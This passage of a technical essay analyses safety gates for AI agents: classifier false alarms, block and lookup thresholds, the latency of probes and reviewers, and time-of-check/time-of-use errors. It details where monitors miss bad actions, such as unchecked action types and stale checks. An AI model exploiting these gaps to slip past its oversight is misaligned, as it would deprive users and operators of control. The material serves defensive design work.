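False alarms can also undo the protection. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would receive twenty wrong denials after about 5,000 actions, enough to make Claude Code go back to asking the user. At 14%, it would take about 143 actions. Users who get too many questions find ways around them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with `python`.

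Checking fewer actions helps as much as a better detector. Suppose all 20 bad actions are among the 720 that leave Codex's sandbox, and the gate checks only those 720. The detector that is wrong 14% of the time then raises 98 false alarms instead of 1,397, and 15% of its alerts are right instead of 1%. With auto mode's error rates, 86% of alerts would be right. But the gate misses every bad action it doesn't check, as auto mode did with the file edits.

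### When a gate should block

How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that a premise is false, given everything the gate knows. Let *C* be the cost of blocking an action whose premise is true, and *H* the harm avoided by blocking one whose premise is false. Allowing the action loses *pH* on average, and blocking it loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so the gate should block when

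p > C / (C + H).

This is the earlier confidence threshold, *L*/(*L* + *g*), restated in terms of doubt, with *H* as the loss and *C* as the gain. If a wrong block is as bad as the harm it might prevent, the doubt threshold is 50%. If the harm is ten times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

When the stakes are high, the threshold for blocking should be very low. If a wrong block causes a one-minute retry and a wrong deletion loses 1,000 hours of work, the gate should block when there is more than about a 1 in 60,000 chance that the premise is false. In the example above, 1 in 500 actions rests on a false premise before any gate is applied. After auto mode, 3.4 of the 20 such actions remain among about 9,943 allowed actions, or 1 in 2,900. That is still about 20 times the threshold. Unless deletions are much safer than the average action, passing this gate isn't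 enough to justify a deletion with these stakes.

The detector that is wrong 14% of the time leaves about 1 bad action in 3,100, almost the same as auto mode, because it misses about as many bad actions. The rate at which a gate misses bad actions limits how dangerous an action it can safely clear, and its false alarms determine how much work it takes to run.

The rule also suggests using different settings for different actions. Auto mode's first stage alone would catch about two more of the 20 bad actions than both stages together, at the price of about 808 more false alarms. That is worth it when *H* is more than about 390 times *C*. For the 1,000-hour deletion, the second stage shouldn't be able to overrule the first. For a file that someone can restore in ten minutes, it should. (The two stages' miss rates differ by only about five of Anthropic's 52 cases, so 390 is a rough figure.)

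### Keeping the costs out of the question

Telling a language model how serious each mistake is and letting it decide can distort its estimate of the risk, as Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They asked four systems, including GPT-5.5 in Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to review code patches, half of which had failed their tests. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one counted equally. In the other, accepting a bad patch counted ten times as much, and the prompt gave the matching risk threshold of about 9%.

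The costs don't affect whether a patch works, so the estimated probability of failure should have stayed the same. It moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Ordinary variation between runs explains some of this movement, and may explain all of it for DeepSeek. In a smaller comparison, three of the four systems gave lower probabilities of failure when bad patches were more expensive, which is more dangerous than giving higher ones.

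The resulting decisions were worse than rejecting every patch. Kudum and colleagues counted a loss of 1 for each good patch rejected and 10 for each bad one accepted, so rejecting everything lost 1 per pair of patches. The four systems lost between 1.4 and 3.7. When a program applied the 9% threshold to the probabilities the same systems had given with equal losses for both errors, the losses fell to between 1.0 and 1.1.

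A gate should therefore ask for the probability without mentioning the costs, and apply the threshold in code. This won't improve a weak score, however. Kudum and colleagues also built a pipeline that asked only for the risk, combined it with a second model's score and applied the costs in code. It accepted 58% to 68% of the patches when the costs were equal, but none when they were ten to one, because its scores could never lower the risk of failure from the initial 50% to below 9%.

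### When to ask or look again

A gate can also check further before it decides. Let *k* be the cost of a question or a lookup, and *r* the share of false premises that it exposes. Assume that it never rejects a true premise. Checking then loses *k* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H* on average, which is less than allowing the action when

p > k / (rH),

and less than blocking it when

p < (C − k) / (C + (1 − r)H).

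If *r* is 1, the first condition is the earlier rule for when to run an accurate lookup. Suppose a wrong block wastes 60 minutes of work, a bad action does 1,000 minutes of damage, and a check takes one minute.

| Available check | Allow if *p* is below | Check if *p* is between | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | – | 5.7% |
| A lookup that exposes every false premise | 0.1% | 0.1% and 98.3% | 98.3% |
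| A reviewer who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 0.7% | 0.7% and 6.4% | 6.4% |

The threshold for a lookup is much lower than the threshold for a block because a needless lookup wastes a minute and a needless block wastes an hour. A weak detector can therefore be useful for choosing which premises to look up. When the detector that is wrong 14% of the time raises an alert, the chance that the premise is false is only 1.2%, which justifies a lookup but not a block. Over 10,000 actions, its alerts would lead to 1,414 lookups, which would take about 24 hours and prevent about 287 hours of damage. Looking up every premise would take 167 hours and prevent 333 hours of damage.

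Sending the question back to the agent also takes few resources, but the agent needs to know what to check. Auto-review gives a reason with each denial, and in OpenAI's internal use Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In most sessions, auto mode now gives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". An agent that wrongly believes a volume belongs to staging can't tell from this text that it should check that belief.

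Questions to a person need a higher threshold because people miss so much. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 5% after 50 requests. At that rate, a one-minute question is worth asking only when *p* is above 2%. The weak detector's alerts, at 1.2%, would no longer be worth showing to such a reviewer, but they would still justify an automatic lookup.

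## How much can be checked before the action has to run?

The last calculation assumed a minute for each lookup, so checking every premise took 167 hours over 10,000 actions. Many checks take less than a second, but the delay still matters because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and a fact can change while the gate is checking it.

Most risky actions have no deadline. Deleting a storage volume can wait an hour without harming anyone, so a gate can run every check it has before a rare, irreversible action. Checks on routine calls need to be faster, because a user who has to wait at every call will probably turn the gate off.

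### How long each check takes

A probe adds very little delay because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, copying activations from every layer and scoring them took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds on six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token as the model writes it, which slowed generation by less than 0.5%. It detected made-up content with an average AUROC of 0.80 in prepared answers and 0.73 in answers the model was writing, though the two tests used different questions. Some probes already monitor production systems for misuse, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

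These times are for probes that read tokens the model is processing anyway. If the gate adds a premise to a copy of the transcript, the model has to process the added text first. This should take a fraction of a second if the server has cached its earlier processing of the transcript.

A one-token classifier can be almost as quick. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs in production. Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds, not counting the network. About 93% of its input is the same instructions every time, so the server can process them once and reuse the result. An agent's gate would probably be slower. Uber's classifier reads user messages and final responses rather than tool calls, and the tests limited its input to 4,096 tokens, while a coding agent's transcript is often far longer.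 In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, took 0.15 seconds per step on tool calls with their history. Anthropic gives no times for the first stage of auto mode.

The delay from a direct question depends on where the question is placed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares three places: a field in the tool call, the text just before the call, and a separate call. The first two add only a few tokens to what the agent writes. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gives typical times of 10 to 100 milliseconds to process a prompt and 5 to 50 milliseconds to generate each token. At those speeds, a separate call with a five-token answer would take an estimated 35 to 350 milliseconds if the model answers without reasoning first.

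A reviewer that reasons takes longer because it has to write its reasoning out. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard that reasoned took 0.66 seconds per example, compared with 0.07 for one that didn't. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.60 seconds per tool call and accounted for 7% of total task time. The *SAFETY SENTRY* guard took 1.57 seconds, while the agent needed 3.75 seconds per step. That guard has only 4 billion parameters, so a reviewer like the one in Codex, which runs on GPT-5.4, could well be slower. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors the delay its reviewer adds, but they give no figure.

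Designs that chain several model calls are slower still. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guards for simulated robots. Guards that made one model call per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds over a whole task, and those that made several took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

Sampling several answers is slow for the same reason. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of 20 seconds or more for five samples of a passage. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers this kind of delay unacceptable for interactive agents. A belief check may take less time, because an answer such as "staging only" is much shorter than a passage and a server can generate the samples in parallel, although running them in parallel doesn't reduce the computation.

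Lookup times depend on where the facts are. In the robot study, a guard that only matched text and states against fixed rules took practically no time. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked an open web page for changes in less than 0.05 seconds. Neither study timed a query to a cloud provider, which also has to cross a network.

A person may approve an action in ten seconds, or take much longer if they are asleep. The main way to reduce the wait is to ask less often. With Auto-review, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

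| Check | Added delay | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on tokens already processed | Under 0.001 s | What the model's activations encode |
| Lookup | Under 0.05 s on an open web page; longer over a network | Whether the premise is true at that moment |
| One-token classifier | 0.02–0.15 s | Whether the call looks dangerous |
| Direct question | 0.04–0.35 s (estimated) | What the model says when asked |
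| Reasoning reviewer | 0.6–1.6 s for small models | Whether the transcript supports the call |
| Five samples | About 20 s (rough estimate) | How consistent the model's answers are |
| Human | Seconds to hours (assumed) | What the user wants, and facts that no system records |

The times come from different models and hardware, so only the large differences are informative. Slower checks don't always give better evidence. A lookup, for example, is among the fastest checks, and it tests the premise itself. The slow checks are mainly useful for premises that no system records.

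### The delay of a two-stage gate

A two-stage gate like auto mode's saves time because few calls need the slow check. Suppose *n* calls reach the gate, the first stage takes *t*₁ seconds, a share *q* of the calls goes on to the second stage, and that stage takes *t*₂ seconds. The total delay is

D = n(t₁ + q t₂).

Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls during a task, and 60 of them reach the gate. Assume that the first stage takes 0.3 seconds and the second stage takes 5 seconds. Let *q* be 8.5%, the share of ordinary calls that auto mode's first stage flagged.

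| Design | Calculation | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check on 60 calls, slow check on 8.5% of them | 60 × (0.3 + 0.085 × 5) | 43.5 s |
| Slow check on all 60 | 60 × 5 | 300 s |
| Slow check on every call | 300 × 5 | 1,500 s |

If the agent needs 3.75 seconds per step, as in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test, the task takes about 19 minutes without a gate. The two-stage gate would add 4% to that time, while a slow check on every call would more than double it. With the two-stage gate, about 55 of the 60 calls would wait 0.3 seconds, and about five would wait 5.3 seconds.

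Two stages are faster than the slow check alone whenever *t*₁ is less than (1 − *q*)*t*₂, which is about 4.6 seconds here. So the first stage doesn't have to be especially quick, but it must flag few calls. A probe that added no delay but flagged 14% of calls would give a total delay of 42 seconds, almost the same as the classifier. A bad action that the first stage lets through never reaches the second.

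A probe can still be a good first stage because it needs little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with language model monitors. The combination typically performed as well as a monitor alone while using a half to a third of the computation. These probes detected high-stakes conversations rather than false premises.

Designers may want to run such a cheap check at every step, but the false alarms add up. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if each check has a false-positive rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

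1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, 20 checks give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. At auto mode's final rate of 0.4%, about one in five tasks with 60 checks would still have at least one wrong block.

The gate also needs a rule for checks that don't finish in time. According to OpenAI, Codex reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials and tells it that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. That is reasonable advice to an agent, but a gate should still hold an irreversible action until the check finishes, because otherwise such actions could run unchecked whenever the server is busy.

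### Four ways to save time

The simplest way to reduce checking is to skip the check for actions that change nothing or are easy to reverse, as auto mode does with file reads and edits inside the project. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a guard that called a language model only before changes to stored data added fewer than one call per conversation on average. Skipping the check leaves no protection against actions that the designer has miscategorized, such as the file edits that cancelled jobs in Ji and colleagues' test. Reading can also cause harm, because a request for a web page can leak a password in the address.

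A gate can also reuse a recent result. If it looked up a volume's environments ten seconds ago and the agent is now retrying the same deletion, it could skip the second lookup. In exchange, it accepts the risk that the answer has changed. Codex is strict about reusing a user's approval. When a user overrides a denial, the approval covers that exact action for one retry, and the retry still goes through the reviewer. (Storing the processed instructions, as Uber's server does, is safer because the classifier still makes a new decision each time.)

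The third option is to start checking while the agent is still reasoning. If a check takes *t* seconds and the agent needs another *r* seconds to finish its tool call, the added delay is only

max(0, t − r).

A five-second lookup that starts four seconds before the call is ready delays the call by one second. The gate could start the lookup when the agent first names a volume in its reasoning, or at the commitment point, which came about halfway through the trace in the maze experiments. The agent may still change its plan, so the gate has to compare the final call with what it looked up, and run another lookup if they don't match. The gate should run only read-only checks early. Starting early also makes the result older by the time the action runs.

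Lookups can also overlap with each other. If the gate sends queries about five premises together, it waits only as long as the slowest one takes. This has little downside beyond some load on the outside system.

The last option is to run the action provisionally, so that someone can undo it if a later check fails. The provider could detach a volume at once and erase its data 24 hours later. An email program could hold a message for ten minutes, and a database could make a set of changes that become permanent only when the gate confirms them.

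An action needs less checking beforehand when less can be lost. With 1,000 hours of work at stake, a five-minute question to a colleague was worth asking if the chance of being wrong was above 1 in 12,000. If detaching the volume limits the loss to 10 hours, that threshold rises to 1 in 120.

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. Detaching PocketOS's volume would have saved the data, but customers would still have lost access until somebody noticed. Nobody can take back a leaked password, and other programs may act on a provisional change before the gate reverses it. A person or program also has to find the mistake in time. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a language model compare the result of each action with what the agent intended. This adds another observation and model call, and they warn that the model's judgements can vary between runs.

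### When a check goes out of date

A slow check has the opposite problem, because the premise may become false between the check and the action. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. For example, the gate confirms that only staging uses a volume, and the deletion then waits for a person's approval. Before the person responds, a colleague attaches the volume to production. The person then approves the deletion, and the agent destroys production data even though every check was correct when it ran.

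Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers. An agent typically looks at a page, spends 5 to 15 seconds deciding what to do, and then acts on a page that may have changed. The tests had nine artificial pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, so that a pop-up appears where the agent was about to click.
- The data changes. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding.
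- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three resisted the layout changes because they selected a button or link rather than a screen position, but they failed in every other case. The researchers timed the changes on the artificial pages to happen while the agent was deciding, so the results show that agents are vulnerable but don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary browsing.

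Actions can usually wait, but not in the expiring cases. If a password is valid for 30 seconds and the agent and gate together take 40, the login will fail every time the agent tries it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at the same problem between tool calls. They took 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and judged that 56 could involve such an error, because a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o as the agent:

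1. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
2. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It relied only on descriptions of the tools, which apparently don't contain enough information.
3. Combining two tools into one, so that the agent didn't stop to think between them, shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

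With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong labelled the sequences by hand, so these figures measure opportunities for an error rather than damage. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on time-of-check errors, Lilienthal and Hong's and the browser study.

An agent's beliefs can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the agent reads a volume's settings at call 20 and deletes the volume at call 280. At 3.75 seconds per step, its information is about 16 minutes old by then. A probe could report the agent's belief at the moment of the deletion, with almost no delay, but that belief would still be based on the old reading. If the settings have changed since call 20, the transcript won't contain the change, so no read-out can detect it. A gate could instead record when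 the agent last read the source of each premise, and repeat the lookup if that was too long ago.

### Tying the check to the action

Jiang and colleagues propose checking again immediately before the agent acts. While the agent is deciding, a monitor in the browser records changes to the page's content and layout. The system then checks this record and, if it contains any relevant change, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one agent that had failed in all 14 cases. With the check in place, the agent didn't fail in any of ten runs of each case. A written warning to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

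The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action. If a price changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during a ten-second gap is

1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15%.

For a gap of 0.13 seconds it is about 0.2%. An attacker who controls the page could time a change to fall within even a short gap, although Jiang and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the agent's thinking time varies. The monitor also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and the reported failure rates don't include these false alarms. A gate with a list of premises could be more selective, cancelling the purchase only if the new price is above $600.

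Rechecking also affects the order of a gate's checks. Running the quick lookups first avoids some slow checks, but the lookup results are then the oldest when the slow checks finish. The gate should therefore repeat the lookups at the end, which usually adds little delay.

Even a very late recheck leaves a gap before the action, unless the system that performs the action also does the checking. A conditional deletion works this way. Suppose the provider gives each volume a version number that goes up whenever someone changes which environments use it. The gate reads that only staging uses the volume, at version 41, and sends the request "delete this volume if it is still at version 41". If someone has attached the volume to production in the meantime, the version is now 42 and the provider refuses. This works only if the provider compares the version and deletes the volume as one indivisible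 step. Jiang and colleagues propose similar conditional actions for browsers, which currently have no general way to do this.

The request should also identify its target by a permanent ID. A path can point to a different directory by the time the action runs, even if it was correct when checked, and a different button can appear at the same position on the screen.

A conditional action can check only facts available to the system that performs it. The provider can confirm which of its environments use a volume, but not that a backup still exists at another company or that the user still wants the deletion. The gate has to recheck those premises itself, as late as it can. If a person approves a deletion at nine o'clock and the agent sends it at eleven, the gate should repeat its lookups at eleven and request the person's approval again if any result has changed.
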